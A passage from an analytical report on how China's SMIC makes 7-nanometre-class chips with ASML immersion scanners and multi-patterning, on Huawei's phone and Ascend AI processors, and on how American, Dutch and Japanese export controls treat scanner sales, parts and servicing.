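2. A deposition machine coats the lines with a thin, even film.
3. An etching machine removes the film from the flat surfaces but leaves it on both sides of each line.
4. Another etching step removes the original lines, so that two thin walls of film stand where each line was.
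5. The fab uses the walls as a mask and etches the pattern into the layer below, at a pitch of 38 to 40 nanometres.

For quadruple patterning, the fab uses the walls as new sacrificial lines and repeats the coating and etching. That halves the pitch again, to a theoretical 19 or 20 nanometres.

Measurements of Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor fit this arithmetic. For *Is SMIC N+3’s Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A’s?*, STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner (2026) examined thin slices of the chip with an electron microscope and compared them with a chip from TSMC's N6 process. STEEL is the teardown laboratory of the American research firm SemiAnalysis, and N+3 is SMIC's name for its newest process.

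| Layer | Pitch, SMIC N+3 | Pitch, TSMC N6 | Patterning SMIC needs with immersion scanners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor fins | 30–32 nm | 34 nm | Quadruple |
| Wiring layer M0 (lowest) | 32.5 nm | about 40 nm | Quadruple |
| Wiring layer M1 | 38 nm | 57 nm | Double |
| Wiring layer M2 | 40 nm | about 40 nm | Double |
| Wiring layer M3 | 44 nm | 40 nm | Double |
| Wiring layers M4–M6 | 80–82 nm | – | Single |

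SMIC most likely made the fins, the raised strips of silicon that carry the current, by printing lines 128 nanometres apart and then dividing that spacing by four. The lines in the M1 layer, which is metal wiring, are as close together as double patterning allows.

### Alignment, cost and time

The walls of film align themselves, so doubling the lines does not require a second alignment. But the walls form continuous loops, so the fab has to use further exposures to cut them into separate wires. It also has to place the vertical connections between layers. A misplaced cut or connection can break a wire or cause a short circuit with its neighbour. In another method, the fab prints half of the lines and then prints the rest in the gaps between them, so any alignment error makes some gaps too narrow and others too wide.

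The wires in the Kirin 9030's lowest metal layer are 21.5 to 24 nanometres wide, which leaves gaps of about 10 nanometres. heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology* gives an overlay error of 1.6 nanometres for the ASML scanner approved for China and less than 1 nanometre for ASML's newest model. The article calls the approved model the NXT:1800Di, presumably a mistake for the 1980Di.

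If alignment errors are independent, they grow with the square root of the number of steps:

combined error = error per step × √(number of steps)

Over four steps, an error of 1.6 nanometres grows to 3.2, about a third of the gap between wires. The NXT:2100i's error of 0.9 nanometres grows to 1.8. Real errors are harder to predict, because a fab can correct the ones that recur but loses accuracy when it uses different scanners for different layers.

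The extra steps also cost money. In *China AI & Semiconductors Rise*, Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) estimated that making a 5-nanometre-class chip without EUV would raise lithography costs by 55 to 60 percent. Lithography accounts for about 30 percent of the total processing cost, so the total would rise by 17 or 18 percent, which they rounded to 20. Defective chips would raise the cost further.

SMIC also produces chips more slowly than TSMC. It takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into finished Ascend processors, Huawei's AI chips, according to JP Morgan estimates reported by the technology site Tom's Hardware. TSMC takes about three months for similar processes.

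Peter Wennink, then ASML's chief executive, predicted in January 2024 that SMIC could not make advanced chips in commercial volumes without EUV. "The yield is going to kill you," he said, referring to the share of chips that work (Koc and Hawkins, 2024, *U.S. chipmaking gear helped make the advanced processor*). SMIC has since supplied chips for several generations of Huawei phones, so he was too pessimistic about small chips, but his warning has held up better for large AI processors.

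### What the teardowns found

SMIC has never publicly confirmed that it makes 7-nanometre chips, so the evidence comes from companies that buy the products and take them apart. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's New Mystery 7nm Chip from Chinese Fab Defies US Sanctions*, the Canadian teardown firm TechInsights found SMIC's first 7-nanometre process, N+1, in a bitcoin-mining chip from MinerVa. CSIS's *In Chip Race, China Gives Huawei the Steering Wheel* dates the first sales to July 2022 at the latest and possibly July 2021. Mining chips are easier to make than phone processors because they lack dense on-chip memory.

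Huawei launched the Mate 60 Pro phone on 29 August 2023. TechInsights found that its Kirin 9000S processor was made with SMIC's second-generation process, N+2, which relied on multi-patterning. James pointed out in *China's SMIC Plays 7 nm Card* that TSMC and Intel had also made 7-nanometre chips without EUV. The phone therefore showed that SMIC had mastered a known method, at least three years after TSMC.

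Huawei used N+2 for two more phone processors before it moved to N+3 with the Kirin 9030. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) describes N+3 as a refined 7-nanometre process, well short of the 5-nanometre processes of TSMC and Samsung. STEEL Team and colleagues measured its density at 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, slightly more than the 107.7 million of TSMC's N6. In 2023, Patel and colleagues had expected N+3 to exceed 130 million and to deliver a true 5-nanometre chip in 2025 or 2026; it arrived in that period but was less dense than they expected.

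Despite the similar density, Huawei's phones were not competitive. The Kirin 9030's fastest processor core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more work on 1 watt. Part of that difference comes from Huawei's circuit design rather than SMIC's machines.

The newest chip, the Kirin 9050 Pro of autumn 2026, consists of two stacked dies, which are pieces of silicon cut from a wafer. 凤凰网's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reports that each die measures about 121 square millimetres. One analyst attributed the processor die to N+3 and the memory die to the older N+2 after studying photographs of them.

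Huawei says the design fits 55 percent more transistors into each square millimetre at the same process node (Li, 2026, *Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro puts LogicFolding to the test*). That figure counts the transistors on both dies but the area of only one, so it does not mean that SMIC can print finer lines. Downing (2026) reports in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* that the lower die is mostly cache and input/output circuits. It is therefore unclear how much of the processor itself Huawei has stacked.

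### Which scanners SMIC used, and whether any rule covered them

A teardown can show the pitch of each layer but not which scanner printed it. STEEL Team and colleagues caution that their images can distinguish double from quadruple patterning, but not EUV from DUV light. Identifying particular scanners therefore depends on unnamed sources, what ASML could legally sell, and what other chipmakers used.

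All three point to the NXT:1980i family. By September 2023, Patel and colleagues had heard that SMIC owned well over 30 advanced immersion scanners from ASML and planned to have 15 in its first 7-nanometre fab by mid-2024. TSMC had used the original 1980i to produce more than 100,000 7-nanometre wafers a month. SMIC also owned the more accurate NXT:2000i, according to Tom's Hardware, so it may have reserved that model for the most demanding layers.

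The 15 scanners would have been enough for large-scale production. Patel and colleagues assumed that each could expose 165 wafers an hour and that a 7-nanometre wafer needs 60 exposures. If they ran continuously for 30 days, the scanners would make about 1.78 million exposures, enough for almost 30,000 finished wafers. Maintenance would reduce that figure, but older scanners could expose some of the less critical layers.

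The dates when SMIC bought its scanners are not public, but it must have had suitable ones before October 2022, because it had worked on N+2 since at least early 2020 and was selling N+1 chips by mid-2022. The Dutch licensing requirement for the 2000i took effect three days after the Mate 60 Pro went on sale, and American and Dutch licensing of the 1980i came later. No Dutch licensing requirement therefore covered the immersion scanners used to make the phone's first processors.

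| Legal position | Machines SMIC could have obtained | Probable role |
|---|---|---|
| Never on an allied control list | Dry scanners, the oldest immersion scanners, and general-purpose Japanese machines | Coarser layers and supporting steps in every generation |
| Bought before a licence requirement | NXT:1980i and 2000i | The Mate 60 Pro's processor and earlier chips |
| Licensed after controls began | American machines from December 2020; any 1980i from September 2024 | American machines for early 7-nanometre production; newer scanners for expansion |

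Koc and Hawkins's sources said that SMIC used American equipment from Applied Materials and Lam Research for the Huawei chip and had obtained it before the October 2022 ban. Some of that equipment already needed a licence, because SMIC had been on the Entity List since December 2020.

The terms of that listing made licences easy to get. According to CSIS, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would normally refuse licences only for items "uniquely required" for chips of 10 nanometres or below. Few machines met that description, because a fab can reuse more than 90 percent of its equipment when it moves from one generation of chips to the next. American companies could also supply some machines from factories in Singapore and Malaysia without a licence. CSIS also reports that after August 2021 the bureau usually refused applications for SMIC's most advanced sites.

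The 2050i and 2100i scanners ASML shipped to China under licence in late 2023 came too late for the first Mate 60 Pro chips, though they may have helped make later ones. The 1980i remained available after the Netherlands began requiring a licence to export it. In October 2025, heise online described the 1980Di as a model ASML was still authorised to sell to China.

Huawei has used networks of affiliates to get around controls on named customers and obtain immersion scanners, according to *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment Export Controls*, a paper from the American think tank IAPS. This makes it hard to tell from the buyer's name which fab will use a scanner.

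### The other tools a 7-nanometre fab needs

Multi-patterning shifts much of the work of forming fine lines from the scanner to deposition and etching machines. If the deposited film is uneven, the finished lines will be uneven too, no matter how accurate the scanner is.

The Kirin 9030 shows how capable SMIC's etching is. Its fins are about 9.5 times as tall as they are wide, compared with 7.8 times on the N6 chip that STEEL Team and colleagues examined. Etching fins this tall and narrow without damaging them is difficult, and a better scanner would not solve that problem.

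SMIC needed American machines as much as Dutch ones to make the 2023 chip. CSIS wrote in October 2023 that every 7-nanometre fab in the world relied on controlled American technology. Industry experts told CSIS that Chinese toolmakers together could supply less than 10 percent of the types of advanced equipment such a fab needs. Patel and colleagues also accused SMIC of buying American and Japanese machines for 28-nanometre production and moving them to 7-nanometre lines. They published no records to prove this, but it is plausible because the two processes share equipment.

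SMIC needed both ASML's scanners and American etching machines in 2023, but the scanners may now be harder to replace. ChinaTalk judges that Chinese etching and deposition technology is now at or near the level advanced chips require, although the machines may be slower and harder to produce in quantity. It sees no comparable substitute for ASML's scanners.

### Huawei's AI processors and the dies from TSMC

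Huawei's Ascend series is the leading Chinese alternative to Nvidia's AI processors. The Ascend 910B has one large processor die, and the 910C has two. Who made these dies matters, because a die made by TSMC doesn't show what SMIC can make with Dutch scanners.

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC in violation of export controls. It puts Huawei's output at 507,000 processors in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those processors would have contained roughly 2.0 to 2.2 million dies. Even if packaging ruined a quarter of all dies, Huawei would have needed 2.6 to 3.0 million, and the TSMC stock could have covered nearly all of them.

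Ascend sales before 2026 are a poor measure of SMIC's production, because SMIC made only some of the dies and the exact mix is unknown. Epoch AI, an American research institute, cites a teardown of an Ascend 910C that found dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix, the two large South Korean memory makers.

### Why large dies are hard for SMIC

The yield of AI processors is lower than that of phone chips mainly because they are larger. A simple model assumes that defects fall at random across the wafer:

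yield = e^(−D × A)

D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre, and A is the die's area in square centimetres. In 2023, Patel and colleagues had heard that D was about 0.14 for SMIC's N+2 process and thought the yield was good.

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, published in March 2025, gives a much more pessimistic figure. In a passage that the industry forum SemiWiki quotes, a source puts the yield of the 910B at about 20 percent. A wafer holds about 80 of these dies, so only about 16 would work fully. In the model, that implies a D of about 0.24.

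| Die | Area | Yield if D = 0.14 | Yield if D = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9030 | about 140 mm² | 82% | 71% |
| Ascend 950 | about 400 mm² | 57% | 38% |
| Ascend 910B | about 665 mm² | 39% | 20% |

These calculated yields do not account for chips that work but run too slowly, and they apply N+2 defect rates to newer N+3 chips. The defect rates that the two accounts of SMIC's yield imply differ by less than a factor of two. The accounts look further apart because one emphasised phone chips and the other large AI dies.

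The table also suggests why Huawei chose smaller dies for the Ascend 950, its main AI processor of 2026. At the higher defect rate, smaller dies would give almost twice as much working silicon from each wafer. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) argued in March that low yields would make N+3 unsuitable for data-centre processors. Epoch AI believes that Huawei nevertheless uses N+3 for the 950, which was already in mass production by March. TechInsights may have been right that low yields make N+3 expensive, but Huawei appears willing to accept the expense.

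About 75 percent of 910Cs survive packaging, according to CSIS's sources, cited in Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions*. At a 20 percent die yield, one wafer would produce 16 good dies, enough for eight 910Cs, of which six would work after packaging. Even 20,000 wafers a month would still be enough for 1.4 million working 910Cs a year. Patel and colleagues estimated SMIC's total advanced capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026.

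### Memory as a separate limit

Most AI processors also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), whose stacked DRAM dies deliver data fast enough to keep the processor busy. A shortage of HBM can stop Huawei from finishing processors even when SMIC has made enough dies for them.

China stockpiled 13 million foreign HBM stacks by Patel and colleagues' count, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung supplied 11.4 million of them, including 7 million in the month between the United States announcing HBM controls in December 2024 and enforcing them.

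The Chinese memory maker CXMT is trying to replace these imports. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026, enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They predicted that without smuggling, Huawei's total output would fall. According to Epoch AI, output rose instead because Huawei designed a version of the Ascend 950 that does not need HBM.

| Ascend processor | Estimated production in 2026 | Memory |
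|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled HBM and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 processors with Chinese HBM is close to the earlier forecast, but the prediction about total output was wrong because slower memory was good enough for some work. The 950PR handles the stage in which an AI model reads a prompt, and this stage depends less on memory speed than writing the answer does.

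Patel and colleagues say CXMT could still buy leading machines from Japanese suppliers for the vertical wiring in HBM. The American control list covers these machines, but Japan's 2023 list did not. If HBM is the tightest limit on Huawei, restricting these machines could reduce its near-term output more than further limits on Dutch immersion scanners would.

### Output in 2025 and 2026

| Year | Source | Estimate |
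|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Patel and colleagues | 805,000 processors, including 653,000 910Cs |
| 2025 | Epoch AI | 800,000 processors |
| 2025 | Bloomberg's sources | about 300,000 910Cs |
| 2026 | Bloomberg's sources | 600,000 910Cs; up to 1.6 million dies across the Ascend range |
| 2026 | Epoch AI | 1.5 million processors |

Bloomberg's figures for the 910C appear in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. Gulf News' *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China* explains that the figure of 1.6 million includes dies in stock and depends on Huawei's own yield estimates. If every processor contained two dies, 1.6 million dies would make only 800,000 processors, about half of Epoch AI's estimate. Bloomberg's sources described a plan made in 2025, whereas Epoch AI modelled the memory supply for each product. Epoch AI's total, though still an estimate,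 is the best current figure, and it is close to the 1.5 million units that Huawei expected to ship in 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal.

Unit counts overstate Huawei's output relative to Nvidia's because Huawei's processors are weaker. By Epoch AI's conversion, Huawei makes the equivalent of 880,000 H100s (an Nvidia processor from 2022) in 2026 and Nvidia makes the equivalent of 23 million, so Huawei produces less than 4 percent as much computing power. IAPS puts China's domestic production at 1 to 2 percent of American companies' output. The lower figure is plausible if one leaves out foreign dies and memory.

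Huawei plans to use the Ascend 960 to narrow its gap with Nvidia. Открытые системы's *В Huawei ускоряют выпуск мощных ИИ-чипов* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward the release of the 960DT by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) predicts that the chip will still trail Nvidia's best.

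### Did the permitted scanners make these chips possible?

SMIC almost certainly made its phone processors with ASML's immersion scanners. An immersion scanner can make every layer measured in the Kirin 9030, TSMC had used the same model for the same generation of chips, and Chinese-made scanners lagged far behind. The Vandenberg Coalition is right that these machines are critical to China's advanced chips, but SMIC also needed American etching and deposition machines.

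The gap between American and allied rules explains less of SMIC's progress. By October 2022, when the American controls were introduced, SMIC already had working 7-nanometre production and had spent two years or more developing N+2. Only a ban around 2020, when the United States itself was still licensing much of SMIC's equipment, might have stopped the Mate 60 Pro's processor. A Dutch ban in October 2022 would mainly have limited expansion, since SMIC was still equipping its first 7-nanometre fab in 2023 and any scanners that arrived that year did so because the Dutch rules were looser than the American ones.

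For AI processors, the claim is weak up to 2025 and stronger from 2026. As its stock of TSMC dies runs out, Huawei now depends much more on SMIC, and therefore on the scanners in SMIC's fabs.

### Have the controls kept China well behind?

China is well behind in advanced chips. SMIC's N+3 process has about half the transistor density of the TSMC process that Nvidia uses for its newest processors, and Epoch AI puts Huawei's AI chips about four years behind Nvidia's. Some of this gap would exist even without the controls, because SMIC already trailed TSMC before 2019 and Nvidia has better software and more experience.

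Huawei's history is better evidence that the controls had an effect. In 2020 it was among the first companies to sell a phone with a 5-nanometre processor, which TSMC made. After the United States cut it off from TSMC, it returned in 2023 with a 7-nanometre processor. In 2026 it still had no chip that matched the 2020 processor's density on a single layer of silicon.

The restriction on EUV probably held SMIC back the most. Industry sources told CSIS that ASML had been ready to ship EUV scanners to China and that SMIC planned to develop a process for them with European research laboratories. For AI processors, the HBM controls have had the clearest effect. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei could have made over 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with enough memory, compared with 300,000 with domestic HBM.

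The limits on immersion scanners have had less effect, since SMIC could keep using the 1980i. Withholding the 2050i and 2100i should raise its costs and lower its yields, but no public figures separate this effect from that of losing EUV. The effect could become more important with SMIC's next process, which STEEL Team and colleagues expect to need quadruple patterning on more layers. That would leave less room for alignment errors.

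SMIC is also licensing N+2 and N+3 to another Chinese chipmaker, Hua Hong, at the government's direction, according to the same team. Controls that apply only to SMIC's fabs will lose some of their effect as other companies learn to make the same chips.

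## Servicing and spare parts for machines already in China

SMIC makes its most advanced chips on scanners it already owns, so a ban on new sales would not reduce its present output, but a ban on servicing might. American companies have been unable to service advanced Chinese fabs since October 2022. The Netherlands requires licences for parts and software for most of the immersion scanners in China, but generally not for the work of ASML's engineers there. ASML still services Chinese customers. If it stopped, advanced fabs would probably lose accuracy and output within a year or two, but there is little evidence that they would stop production.

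### What keeps the machines running

Chipmaking machines need constant maintenance, according to ChinaTalk. ASML and Tokyo Electron station full-time staff at their customers' fabs to calibrate the machines, replace parts and do preventive maintenance, because a fab loses money whenever a machine is idle.

An immersion scanner's light source, an excimer laser that fires electric pulses through a gas mixture, is one of the parts that wear out. When it does, an ASML engineer replaces it, usually with one from Cymer, a Californian company that ASML owns, or from Gigaphoton in Japan. The lens and the wafer stage (the table that moves the wafer beneath the lens) also contain parts with set replacement intervals, according to *美方欲切断在华DUV维保，荷兰：美国不是ASML的老板* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu.

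Software accounts for much of a scanner's accuracy. Graphien, a pseudonymous engineer with decades in the industry, wrote in *Lithography* (2024) that ASML had achieved many of its overlay improvements with new correction algorithms or additional measurements, and could change a scanner's performance by remote update. A fab that lost ASML's support would keep its current software but get no new corrections when it changed its process. It would also struggle to trace unusual faults, because scanners generate data that even the fabs running them cannot see, according to *Lithography War* (2026) by @lithos_graphein, apparently the same engineer.

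Huxiu reports that Chinese fabs can do some everyday maintenance themselves but still rely heavily on ASML to calibrate the core modules, diagnose complex faults, and repair or replace parts.

Etching machines need simpler but more frequent maintenance. The reactive gases that cut into the wafer also damage the inside of the chamber, so engineers have to clean it and replace worn parts regularly. These parts are much easier to copy than a lens or a wafer stage.

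Sources differ on how often a scanner needs service. The Vandenberg Coalition says that immersion machines require constant servicing from ASML. The American Enterprise Institute's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) says they need specialised maintenance about every six months, which ASML often provides on site. Graphien wrote that they can often run for months without maintenance and much longer before they need a spare part. These accounts can all be right, because SMIC alone had well over 30 advanced immersion scanners by September 2023. Servicing each one twice a year would mean more than 60 major services annually, which would be constant work for engineers even if each scanner ran for months between visits.

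### How many scanners China has

The most detailed estimate puts the number of ASML immersion scanners in China at about 343 in early 2026.

| Model | Estimated number | Licence needed for parts from the Netherlands |
|---|---|---|
| NXT:2100i | 6 | Yes |
| NXT:2050i | 22 | Yes |
| NXT:1980i | about 270 | Yes |
| NXT:1970i and older | about 45 | Yes for the 1970i, no for the oldest models |

The figures come from Huxiu, which republished them from the Chinese chip-news account 芯智讯. That account attributes them to "a related report" without naming it, so they can't be traced further. According to 芯智讯, the report used public data to estimate cumulative imports, and the total is not a count of working machines. The breakdown has no line for the NXT:2000i, although SMIC reportedly owns some, so the report may have grouped them with another model or missed them.

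@lithos_graphein gives a similar total, about 350, and says all of them are in operation, but cites no source. The number could be the same estimate rounded up.

A separate calculation by AEI supports the general scale. It multiplies the 129 immersion scanners that ASML sold worldwide in 2024 by China's 70 percent share, which gives about 90 machines. If both estimates are right, more than a quarter of the Chinese fleet arrived that year, so many of the scanners are fairly new and their most durable parts should last for some time.

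Larger numbers in the press measure other things. ASML's China president, Shen Bo, said in November 2023 that the company had about 1,400 machines installed in China, but this included measuring equipment, according to TMTPost's *ASML Has Installed 1,400 Lithography and Metrology Machines in China* (2023). Some outlets also reported that China would have 600 of ASML's DUV machines by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *ASML to Install 600 DUV Chipmaking Tools in China by 2025* later corrected this as a mistranslation. Shen had said that ASML wanted to be able to build that many DUV machines each year for all its customers.

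### American rules

An American toolmaker needs a licence to supply parts or labour for any machine in a Chinese fab that makes advanced chips. The US government normally refuses the licence if the fab is Chinese-owned. The rule also applies to individual American citizens, but since October 2023 it has exempted those who work for companies based in the Netherlands, Japan and other close partner countries. Lam Research can still service its machines at a fab that makes only older chips and is not on the Entity List.

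American law also limits ASML's servicing. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* reports that Peter Wennink, ASML's former chief executive, has said the company can service most machines in China but not with American spare parts. He was presumably referring to restricted customers, since American parts do not need a licence for every Chinese fab. If Cymer ships a laser part from California to SMIC's most advanced fab, for example, the American end-use control applies regardless of Dutch law. Such fabs have kept running since 2022, so they must have obtained light-source parts another way, perhaps from Gigaphoton, from stocks or under an American licence.

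American technology controls can also affect hiring. ChinaTalk found an ASML job advertisement for field engineers in China which said that the work involved technology controlled under American export rules and that candidates needed legal authorisation to access it.

### Dutch rules on parts, software and labour

Several accounts say the Netherlands simply permits servicing. ChinaTalk writes that the Netherlands and Japan both let their companies service equipment in Chinese fabs even if they could no longer sell it there. The trade journalist van Gerven (2026), in *US bill targets ASML’s immersion business in China with expanded export curbs*, also says the Dutch government, unlike the American one, still allows servicing.

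But in September 2024 the Dutch foreign ministry told Reuters that ASML needs a licence to supply spare parts and software updates for restricted machines it has already sold to China. AJOT (2024), a transport trade journal that carried the Reuters report, says the requirement had just expanded to the 1970i and 1980i machines. The ministry also indicated that it had no plans to limit servicing further.

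These accounts are compatible because servicing combines goods, information and labour, and Dutch law treats them differently.

The September 2024 order, published in the Staatscourant, covers the listed scanners and "specially designed" parts and accessories for them. ASML therefore needs a licence to send a new wafer stage for a 1980i to China, even if it sold the scanner years before the rule existed. It does not need one for a standard pump that fits many kinds of machine. At least 298 of the estimated 343 scanners are listed models, so the requirement applies to parts for almost nine-tenths of them, but not to parts for dry scanners.

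The order does not define "specially designed", which could matter for parts that fit both listed and unlisted machines. Graphien expected the banned and permitted scanners to share most spare parts, so enforcement would depend on knowing where each part went. This became less of a problem once the control list covered the 1980i as well as the more advanced models.

**Software.** The order covers software specially designed for the use of a listed scanner, which includes the updates that ASML sends to its customers.

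Technology "required" for the use of a listed scanner also needs a licence. The order adopts the definitions and general notes of the EU's common list, under which "use" includes installation, maintenance and repair. But "required" technology means only the know-how responsible for the performance that the order controls. This might include instructions for keeping a scanner's overlay below 2.4 nanometres, but would not include instructions for changing a filter.

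A general note also exempts the minimum know-how needed to repair a machine whose export the government authorised. This covers basic repair instructions for a 2050i that ASML sold under licence. It is less clear whether the note covers a 1980i sold in 2022, because that sale did not require a Dutch licence. Since November 2025 the more capable scanners have been on the EU list, where the entry on technology does not mention use.

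An engineer generally does not need a Dutch licence to calibrate a scanner in Shanghai, because Dutch restrictions on services mainly concern weapons of mass destruction. Graphien was therefore right that Dutch licensing places no time limit on technical services, but wrong that it covers only physical goods.

### How the Dutch government has used its power over parts

In April 2024 the Biden administration urged the Netherlands to order companies to stop servicing sensitive machines sold before the Dutch controls, according to Fortune's *US widens chip controls, leans on Netherlands to stop fixing chipmaking machines* (2024). That August, according to Graphien, Bloomberg's sources said the Dutch government would let ASML's licences for scanner parts expire at the end of the year.

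ASML was still servicing Chinese customers in April 2026, according to AI Policy Bulletin's *Dutch Export Controls Don’t Go Far Enough on China* (2026). The Dutch government had probably renewed some of the licences or issued new ones, since ASML could hardly have maintained the listed scanners for more than a year with only the parts already in China.

The government also seems not to have intended to examine every part, because it forecast only a handful of extra applications a year when it put the 1970i and 1980i under licensing. China alone has about 270 machines of the 1980i type. If the forecast included spare parts, the government must have expected to issue broad licences that each covered many shipments.

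Domino Theory's *Dutch aim to create strategic autonomy with chip gear export controls* argued that the 2024 rules would affect China mainly through servicing, because they filled a gap in the enforcement of American controls. The Dutch government gained the power to cut off specially designed parts, but there is no public evidence that it has used this power against a whole fab. The government may have been stricter about upgrades. Tom's Hardware's *China is squeezing more life out of ASML's older DUV tools*, citing the Financial Times, says that new restrictions have narrowed what ASML can legally service or upgrade, and that Chinese fabs have turned to other suppliers.

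### Japanese rules

Japan's position on servicing has to be inferred from METI's list, where most entries cover complete machines and only some cover parts, such as pellicles for EUV masks. A replacement chamber part for a listed etching machine therefore needs a licence only if it has its own entry or a catch-all control applies. Since May 2025 Japan has also controlled equipment designed to upgrade immersion scanners.

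Under Japan's rules, software for using the listed machines needs a licence, as does technology for designing or making them. Repair instructions are not covered unless they also reveal how to build the machine. Japan's controls on services cover only work connected with weapons of mass destruction. Tokyo Electron hires field engineers in China, and they normally need no permission from METI for their work there.

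| | American toolmaker | ASML | Tokyo Electron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers' work at an advanced Chinese fab | Licence, normally refused | No licence, unless linked to certain weapons | No licence, unless linked to weapons of mass destruction |
| Specially designed parts | Licence, normally refused | Licence for listed machines | Licence only for parts with their own entry |
| Software for using the machine | Licence, normally refused | Licence for listed machines | Licence for listed machines |
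| Repair know-how | Licence, normally refused | Licence for some know-how on the 1970i and 1980i | No licence, unless it covers design or manufacture |

The table shows what each company needs from its own government. ASML and Tokyo Electron must also follow American law when they use certain American parts.

Japan is the most permissive of the three countries on parts. A Dutch minister can already stop exports of most specially designed scanner parts by refusing licences, while METI, Japan's trade ministry, would first have to add many more parts to its control list.

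### The claim that fabs would stop within a year

Some experts believe that China's advanced machines would all be inoperable within a year without foreign servicing, ChinaTalk reports. The estimate seems to come from *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025), a commentary from the Center for a New American Security. TrendForce reports a different version, in which losing ASML's routine maintenance would sharply degrade China's immersion scanners within a year. This claim is weaker and more plausible, because a degraded scanner can still print chips.

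A scanner on a six-month schedule would miss two rounds of specialised maintenance in a year. The effect depends on whether the fab can find other engineers and parts.

Engineers are easier to replace. ASML's and Tokyo Electron's field staff in China are mostly Chinese, and both companies hire them locally or through subcontractors. ChinaTalk argues that if the companies left, the fabs could hire the same people at higher salaries. But ASML sends some specialists from the Netherlands and elsewhere, and losing them would affect the fabs most in rare and difficult repairs.

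ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, also says that other technicians would soon take over the repairs, and that a ban would push Chinese fabs to develop skills they would keep if the policy changed. He has a commercial reason to say so, since servicing and upgrades brought ASML €3.29 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about 28 percent of its revenue, by Huxiu's figures, though only part of that came from China. But his argument about labour fits what is known of ASML's hiring.

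Parts are the harder problem. The Chinese company Beijing RSLaser might be able to supply light sources. ChinaTalk adds that unauthorised suppliers of spare parts are common in the chip industry, often because of leaked designs. Chinese fabs have already used grey-market components and reverse engineering to improve the overlay of ASML's NXT scanners, according to the Financial Times report. That suggests considerable skill with the machine's most sensitive systems. But grey-market parts can be genuine ASML parts that reached China through intermediaries, and tighter government controls would shrink that supply.

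Stocks of spare parts would also keep the machines running for longer. In 2024 Graphien expected Chinese companies to stockpile key parts, and predicted that the restricted scanners would run well into 2025, and perhaps beyond, even if the licences for parts expired. Fabs have since had two more years to prepare. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmap examined* reports that they are arranging for third-party engineers and grey-market parts in case ASML has to leave. A fab can also take parts from one scanner to repair others.

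The same engineer thought that every scanner without spare parts would eventually become useless. By 2026 @lithos_graphein was more worried that a ban would let the state-owned toolmaker Shanghai Aishengna service all the scanners and take them apart to copy them. Neither article predicts that the scanners would suddenly stop working.

### Accuracy and the choice of machines

A scanner would probably become too inaccurate for advanced chips well before it broke down. Alignment errors add up over the several steps of SMIC's 7-nanometre process. If poor calibration raised a scanner's overlay error from 1.6 to 2.4 nanometres, the combined error over four steps would rise from 3.2 to 4.8 nanometres, or from about 10 to 15 percent of the pitch of the finest wires in Huawei's Kirin 9030. More chips would fail, though the scanner could probably still make 28-nanometre chips or print the coarser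 layers of advanced ones.

A servicing ban would therefore affect advanced fabs first. But those fabs need only a small share of China's scanners. Under Patel and colleagues' assumptions about scanner speed and exposures per wafer, SMIC would need about 30 scanners running continuously to process 60,000 advanced wafers a month, its estimated capacity for 2026. It would need about 50 if each wafer took 100 exposures instead of 60. Those 30 to 50 scanners are 10 to 17 percent of the roughly 300 in China that are 1980i models or better.

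The government could thus give advanced fabs the best machines and most of the spare parts, and let fabs for older chips bear the losses. This would be slow and expensive, because the scanners belong to different companies and must be carefully reinstalled and recalibrated after every move. Real fabs also need extra machines to cover downtime. Even so, a ban could disable much of the fleet without ending AI chip production, and its first large effect might be a shortage of chips for cars and appliances.

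### What happened when American engineers left

American toolmakers withdrew their engineers from the memory maker YMTC after the October 2022 rules, but YMTC survived. *China Semicap*, a May 2026 report for the brokerage Bernstein (Lin, Rasgon and colleagues, 2026), forecast that YMTC would start up one new fab that year and two more in 2027. It also said that YMTC and its fellow memory maker CXMT had to switch away from American suppliers.

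YMTC may have replaced many of its American machines, so its growth does not prove that it kept them running. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chip tool makers posted record 2025 revenues while margins slipped*, Chinese suppliers provided more than half of the equipment for YMTC's third fab in Wuhan.

SMIC provides better evidence about maintenance. It made the Mate 60 Pro's processor with etching and deposition machines that it had obtained from Lam Research and Applied Materials before the October 2022 ban. The two companies could no longer service its advanced fabs without a licence, but SMIC launched the processor in 2023 and moved to its improved N+3 process two years later. Whether SMIC found other ways to maintain the American machines or replaced them, the loss of American servicing did not stop an advanced fab within a year.

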